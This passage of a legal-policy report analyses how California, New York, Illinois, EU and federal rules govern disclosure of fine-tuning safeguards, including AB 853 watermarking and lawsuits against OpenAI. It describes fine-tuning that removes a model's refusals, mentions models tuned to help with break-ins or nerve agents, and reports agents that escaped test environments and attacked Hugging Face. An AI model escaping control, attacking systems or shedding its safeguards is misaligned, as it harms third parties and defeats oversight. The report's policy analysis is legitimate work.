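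A tuning customer that offers its tuned model to Californians can therefore be a developer under this act, even if the tuning took only minutes. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) supports this reading and says the definition covers tuning a third party's model. Goodwin (2025) warns that the act could apply to "a vast array of businesses" that use leading models in their products. But under the EU's rules, a customer has to publish a training summary only if its changes are large enough to make it a provider.

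The customer could argue that its tuning did not materially change the model. This might work if the tuning only changed how the model formats dates. A company that advertises its chatbot as more accurate than the original would struggle to make that argument, and most companies pay for tuning to improve performance.

For example, a company in Fresno that sells locks tunes an open-weight model on 30,000 answers its staff have given to customers, then offers the chatbot free on its website. The act applies regardless of whether users pay. The company must publish a summary of its data, including:

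- where the answers came from and how they serve the chatbot's purpose;
- roughly how many there are, and of what type;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the company bought or licensed them;
- when the company collected them and first used them;
- whether it cleaned or processed them, and why;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially from existing examples.

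Many of the answers explain how to open a lock without a key. After tuning, the chatbot also helps people who say they want to break into a neighbour's house, which the original model refused to do. The company can publish everything on the list without mentioning this change, or even knowing about it. A careful reader might suspect a problem from the description of the data, but the act does not require the company to test the chatbot or report the results.

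Disclosures under the act could indirectly reveal something about safeguards in two ways. If the company removed answers about breaking into safes, it would have to disclose that it had cleaned the data and for what purpose. The act also defines training to include testing and validating, so it seems that a company that tested its tuned model with a set of harmful requests would have to include that set in its summary. Readers would learn that a test took place, but not how many requests the model refused.

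It is less clear whether the Fresno company must also describe the data behind the original model. The act covers data "used by the developer" to train the system, which suggests that only the company's own data counts. But the required summary covers datasets used in the system's "development", which arguably include the original data. The narrower reading is more practical because a tuning customer often cannot find out what data the original developer used. Linking to the original developer's documentation, if it exists, would be a sensible precaution.

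Some tuning customers, such as a firm that tunes a model only for its own staff to write letters, fall outside the act because the public does not use their models. The act also excludes systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, as well as some national security systems.

The act might also cover tuning hosts. The law firm Pillsbury says that "any service provider that is engaged in retraining or fine-tuning" an existing generative model could be in scope. A host that tunes a model and offers it to everyone is clearly covered, but a host that produces a private copy for one business has a good argument that it is not. An earlier draft, also on the CalMatters page, covered systems "for use by a third party for free or for a fee", and the Legislature replaced this with "members of the public". The change suggests that the act does not cover a host that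 supplies only a single client, so the client would be responsible for the documentation once it offers the model publicly. The host would not have to explain how it screens training files in either case.

### AB 853 and model repositories

AB 853 covers platforms that host models for download. It amends the California AI Transparency Act, which requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users to mark what their systems create. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that AB 853 postponed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026. The duty for hosting platforms begins on 1 January 2027.

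Mayer Brown (2025) describes a hosting platform as a website or application that lets California residents download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, whether or not anyone pays. This closely fits a model repository. From January, such a platform must not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required disclosures in its output. These include a latent disclosure, a hidden mark that identifies content as AI-generated. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the latent disclosure applies to images, video and audio, and must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove where technically feasible. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

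Suppose a repository hosts a popular image generator that puts a hidden mark in every picture. In February 2027, a user uploads a copy they tuned on fashion photographs. A researcher then shows the repository that the copy no longer adds the mark. If the marking rules apply to this copy, AB 853 requires the repository to stop offering it to Californians. The repository also hosts a language model that someone has tuned to answer questions about nerve agents. AB 853 does not require the repository to remove that model, because it produces text and the law covers how content is marked, not what the content helps people do.

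The law may not apply to the image generator. The platform's duty refers to disclosures under the existing act, which binds only makers with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and the person who uploaded the tuned copy almost certainly has far fewer. The repository could argue that a system isn't missing a required disclosure if nobody had to add one. But the Legislature wrote a separate rule for platforms, and that rule would achieve little if it covered only models whose makers already had the same duty. This uncertainty probably affects most tuned image models.

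The word "knowingly" also limits what repositories have to do. A platform that never tests its models may not know which ones fail to mark their output, though it could hardly claim ignorance after receiving a convincing complaint. Descriptions of the duty don't suggest that a repository must run such tests or publish how it looks for unmarked models. Because the duty is to withhold certain systems, a repository may comply fully without leaving any public record.

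A tuning host that keeps the weights on its own servers seems to fall outside this rule because it does not offer them for download. A service that lets customers download their tuned weights might be a hosting platform on a literal reading, since the definition does not require the download to be open to everyone. It would then have to withhold any tuned image model that it knew did not add the required marks, but it could still keep its screening of training files private.

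### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Federal pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, could remove some of these duties, but as of 2 December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts so far as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by a federal agency.

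President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not repeal any of them, so developers still have to prepare for the New York and Illinois acts. But a state that depends on the funds might weaken its law.

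Litigation has not yet settled anything either. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before a court ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC lacks the power to pre-empt state law. Until a court considers the FTC's theory, it is unclear whether that theory could also threaten a duty to publish safety information.

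GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (June 2026) reported on a draft bill in Congress that would have suspended state laws related to AI development for three years. Such broad wording could threaten AB 2013 as well as the three frontier laws, since documenting training data is plainly related to development.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would prevent states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are also the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although "new" could be read to mean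 that existing laws would survive.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The table shows how the two versions would probably affect each duty.

| State duty | Section 9(b) as introduced | The floor proposed in November |
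|---|---|---|
| Publishing frameworks and transparency reports (California, New York, Illinois) | Threatened, if existing laws count as "new" obligations | Survives where it is more protective than the federal act |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Threatened on the same condition | Survives unless the federal act is stricter |
| Reporting critical safety incidents (all three states) | Threatened on the same condition | Survives where it is more protective |
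| Documenting training data (AB 2013) | Probably safe, unless courts treat it as risk transparency | Probably safe |
| Withholding unmarked generators (AB 853) | Probably safe, because the duty falls on platforms | Probably safe |

The duties that come closest to covering fine-tuning safeguards are therefore the most at risk. New York's requirement for a detailed framework might well survive under a federal floor, but that would depend on whether more detail makes a law "more protective". If Congress instead banned all state transparency rules and replaced them with weak federal ones, the public could lose even the general accounts that developers must publish now.

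A complete ban looks less likely after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and that the new members take office in January. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The National Governors Association also asked Congress in November to preserve state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. But the governors accept that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, which could include the catastrophic risks that the three frontier laws address.

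At a debate on federal preemption on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is fair for AB 2013, which can apply to a shop with one tuned chatbot, but much less convincing for the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that even a three-year ban on state AI laws would be too long because the technology changes so quickly.

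A federal law could replace part of the state rules even if Congress does not pre-empt them. New York's regulator may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of the state's own. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as those in SB 315.

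## What have companies published under these laws, and has anyone enforced them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a framework for California's SB 53. OpenAI's framework also serves as a public summary under the EU Code of Practice. It doesn't mention fine-tuning, although OpenAI's customer manual describes checks on tuned models. Enforcement began in August 2026, when the European Commission sent AI companies its first binding requests for information. California sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. As far as the public record shows, neither the requests nor the lawsuit concerns customers' fine-tuning.

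### Who has signed the Code of Practice

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI, which has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. The 21 are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. New signatures can take a while to appear on the list.

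A company's signature doesn't reliably show whether it tests its models against fine-tuning attacks, because that commitment applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and many of the 21 companies probably have no such model.

Several developers whose models customers can fine-tune have not signed at all. For example, Microsoft's Foundry platform includes open models from Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), and neither company is on the list of signatories.

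Many large developers also have a voluntary safety policy, which sets out how they test for and respond to severe risks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing these policies in September 2023 and that twelve had done so by December 2025. The table covers eight large developers.

| Company | EU Code of Practice, September 2026 | Among METR's twelve companies, December 2025 |
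|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Whole Code | Yes |
| Anthropic | Whole Code | Yes |
| Google | Whole Code | Yes, through Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Not on the list | Yes |
| Microsoft | Whole Code | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Whole Code | No |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | Yes |
| xAI | Safety and Security Chapter only | Yes |

A voluntary policy does not automatically satisfy SB 53, which requires a framework to cover ten topics. A company can add the missing topics to its existing policy or write a separate document for the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document.

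### Two frameworks for SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, praised the law for giving developers flexibility in implementing safety measures. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control, along with mitigations and the response to safety incidents. These descriptions are too general to show how the framework treats fine-tuning.

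OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California and the EU. It is the full framework that SB 53 requires in California, but only the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU's Code. The AI Office may therefore have a longer account of OpenAI's safeguards than anyone in California does.

OpenAI also keeps its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Keeping two documents can reduce a company's legal risk, because a promise to test every tuned model is riskier in the framework that SB 53 requires than in a voluntary policy.

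However, the new framework and the older Preparedness Framework are only partly separate. The new framework describes the two documents as together setting out OpenAI's practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of governance. A lawyer could therefore argue that some promises in the Preparedness Framework are also part of the legal framework. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document.

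### What OpenAI's framework covers

The framework describes dangerous capabilities in much more detail than safeguards. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For instance, a model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The section on mitigations is about a page long and does not specify which safeguards apply at which tier.

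The table compares the framework of 28 May 2026 with what a reader interested in fine-tuning would look for.

| Subject | What the framework contains | Customers' fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models under SB 53 and systemic-risk models under the AI Act | Relevant only if a tunable model meets one of these definitions |
| Tests of capabilities | A set of tests before deployment, with expert and outside evaluations as further evidence | No mention of whether testers tune the model |
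| Safety mitigations | "Appropriate" measures that take account of the model's capability, release and distribution | No mention of vetting customers, screening files or testing tuned models |
| Monitoring after release | Classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations | No mention, though these tools could cover tuned models |
| Outside experts | Possible stress tests of safeguards when a model nears a new risk tier | No mention of fine-tuning attacks |
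| Protection of unreleased weights | Encryption, access controls and logging | Not relevant, because this concerns theft and insiders |
| Reasons to update a Model Report | Among others, "further post-training" that materially changes capabilities | Probably OpenAI's own training only |
| Redactions | None marked | None marked |

The framework therefore does not describe fine-tuning as a threat or as a service that needs safeguards. Its closest reference is to "further post-training", meaning training after the initial stage, which could in principle include a customer's tuning. But that sentence concerns changes in a model's capabilities, and a customer might remove a model's refusals without changing its capabilities.

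OpenAI's passage on testing is more useful because it treats a one-off attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use. This caution suits fine-tuning, since customers may find improvements that the testers missed. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's testers use fine-tuning themselves, which the EU Code lists as a technique for bringing out a model's abilities.

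OpenAI decides every six months whether the Model Reports on its most capable models need an update. Its framework requires no update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code is stricter because it also requires OpenAI to consider changes in propensities and affordances. Opening a tuning service changes a model's affordances but not its capabilities, so OpenAI could skip the regular update in that case under the framework as worded.

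Another provision might close this gap. OpenAI promises an update when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as riskier uses of the model, has materially undermined its reasons for accepting a model's risk. A new fine-tuning service could qualify if OpenAI had relied on the model's refusals when it accepted that risk. The framework is only a summary for EU purposes, so OpenAI may apply the Code's full test in practice.

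### Tests on a tuned copy

OpenAI records its risk assessments for each model in a Model Report, which it treats as SB 53's transparency report. It also publishes details in a system card when it launches a model. These documents could contain information about fine-tuning that the framework leaves out.

A developer's staff might tune a copy of a model to stop refusing and then test it. If the copy answers 80 of 100 hard questions about pathogens correctly, the result shows roughly what an attacker could gain by removing the refusals. It doesn't measure the safeguards on the developer's tuning service, because the result would be the same whether the service rejected every harmful training file or accepted all of them.

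The other kind describes how the developer controls customers' tuning, for example by screening every file and blocking a tuned model that fails a safety test. This alone doesn't show how dangerous a model would become if a harmful file got through. A regulator needs both kinds to judge the risk of a tuning service. A customer with an honest purpose would probably learn more from the description of the controls, if it included error rates.

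A system card also cannot describe fine-tuning checks created after it was published, unless the developer updates it. Developers usually publish the card when a model launches, but they may open the model to fine-tuning months later, as Google did with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Why OpenAI might have left tuning out

OpenAI describes tests of tuned models in its customer manual, so their omission from its framework does not mean that it has no safeguards on fine-tuning. Likewise, if Microsoft's framework left out fine-tuning, that would not show that the company had stopped screening training files.

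OpenAI may have had no duty to discuss fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 models it offers for supervised fine-tuning exceed the compute thresholds in either law. In the EU, providers also still have extra time to bring models of that age into compliance. OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations three weeks before it published the framework.

These reasons do not cover existing customers, who could still start tuning jobs in May, or Microsoft, which lets approved customers tune GPT-5. If GPT-5 is above the thresholds, OpenAI's framework applies to it, and Microsoft's approval process may help keep its risk acceptable. OpenAI promises to consider how it distributes a model but does not mention resellers.

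The omission may also reflect how little SB 53 requires. Under the law, a developer must describe how it "approaches" mitigations, and OpenAI does so in general terms throughout. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it trains models to refuse or how strict its filters are, so the omission of fine-tuning is weak evidence that it considers the risk unimportant.

OpenAI's framework has no redactions, which supports this reading. SB 53 would normally have required a notice if OpenAI had removed details of its tuning checks, so the framework probably never included them.

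On the available evidence, OpenAI's silence is probably lawful in California, unless the company relies on its tuning checks to prevent a catastrophe. It seems unlikely to do so for the GPT-4.1 service, because none of the service's published test categories is specific to chemical or biological weapons.

One company's framework cannot show what others disclose. Google has more reason than OpenAI to describe its fine-tuning checks, because Google is expanding fine-tuning while OpenAI is closing it. Amazon and Microsoft let customers fine-tune other developers' models, and their own frameworks may not need to cover those models.

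### The Commission's information requests

The European Commission was in contact with AI companies before its enforcement powers took effect. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, on 31 July 2026, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about hacking incidents before they became public. In both cases, models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems.

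The formal requests followed on 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets:

- The first concerned safety and security, independent evaluations, and the monitoring of models once they are on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It also asked how they comply with copyright law.

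News reports sometimes merge the two. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) links all 30-plus companies to safety and security measures. Mondaq's account is more precise and fits Blankvoort and colleagues' finding that only five public training summaries existed in January.

The second set of requests is very unlikely to produce information about fine-tuning safeguards, because the training summary does not have to cover customers' files. The question about monitoring in the first set is more likely to do so. A developer that runs customers' tuned models on its own servers could reasonably be expected to explain whether it monitors them too. But if it treats them as its customers' models rather than versions of its own, it might describe only the monitoring of the original model.

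The Commission seems more concerned about models that act on their own than about customers who misuse them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission's requests for information followed incidents in which models escaped from their test environments. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the risks are currently mainly in cybersecurity. She described help with biological weapons as a possible future danger. The loss of refusals through fine-tuning matters most for that danger, so fine-tuning may not be an early priority for the Commission.

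By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from Chinese and other companies. Arab 48 points out that a request does not prove that a company broke the law. The replies go to the Commission, so even a detailed answer about fine-tuning might never reach the businesses that use the service.

The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it. According to etailment, it told the German technology site Heise that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Officials could use such an environment to fine-tune a model on harmful examples themselves, if they had the weights or access to the provider's fine-tuning service.

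### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI around 1 October. His office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

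Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the protections of its public models when it trains and tests experimental ones. OpenAI had reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

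OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

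The state brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one under public nuisance law. Neither is brought directly under SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, because the word "unlawful" lets the state rely on violations of other laws.

The older laws have advantages for the attorney general. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk, but under the Unfair Competition Law the state can challenge misleading safety claims without proving a danger on that scale. It can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

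The fines could be modest. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more than the fines.

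### What the lawsuit could mean for tuning services

The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Under SB 53, this is a violation only if the policy is part of the published framework, and OpenAI's framework would be difficult to enforce. The framework applies to covered models that OpenAI has released, but to internal ones only in some cases, so it may not cover an experimental model under test. Its promise to implement "appropriate" mitigations is also very open to interpretation. The attorney general would have difficulty enforcing a similarly vague promise about fine-tuning.

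The claim about misleading statements is easier to apply to fine-tuning. California argues that OpenAI reassured the public about safeguards while working with models that lacked them. A company could face a similar argument if it advertises that its model refuses harmful requests while selling a service that can remove those refusals. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the argument could also apply to a false claim about screening for hate speech, which SB 53 does not cover.

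SB 53 gives the attorney general no special right to see unredacted documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, an attorney general might have to go to court to get the error rates of a fine-tuning service's screening.

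### Private lawsuits and changes to SB 53

Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that law instead of SB 53. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand, and ask the court to order changes. Their examples involve attacks by autonomous agents, not fine-tuned models.

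The case will test a kind of lawsuit that tuning customers might also be able to bring. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Nonprofits may struggle to show such a loss. A business could show one more easily if it paid for a tuning service because of a false claim about the service's safety tests. It would still have to prove that the claim was false, and the service may have published too little to make that possible.

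Other state cases are less relevant. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over problems they attribute to ChatGPT, such as dangerous medical advice and harm to children. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their frontier AI laws until 1 January 2027, when the laws take effect.

SB 53 may change before anyone brings a case directly under it. OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Amendments that respond to the attack would most likely address testing and the control of autonomous agents, not customers' fine-tuning.
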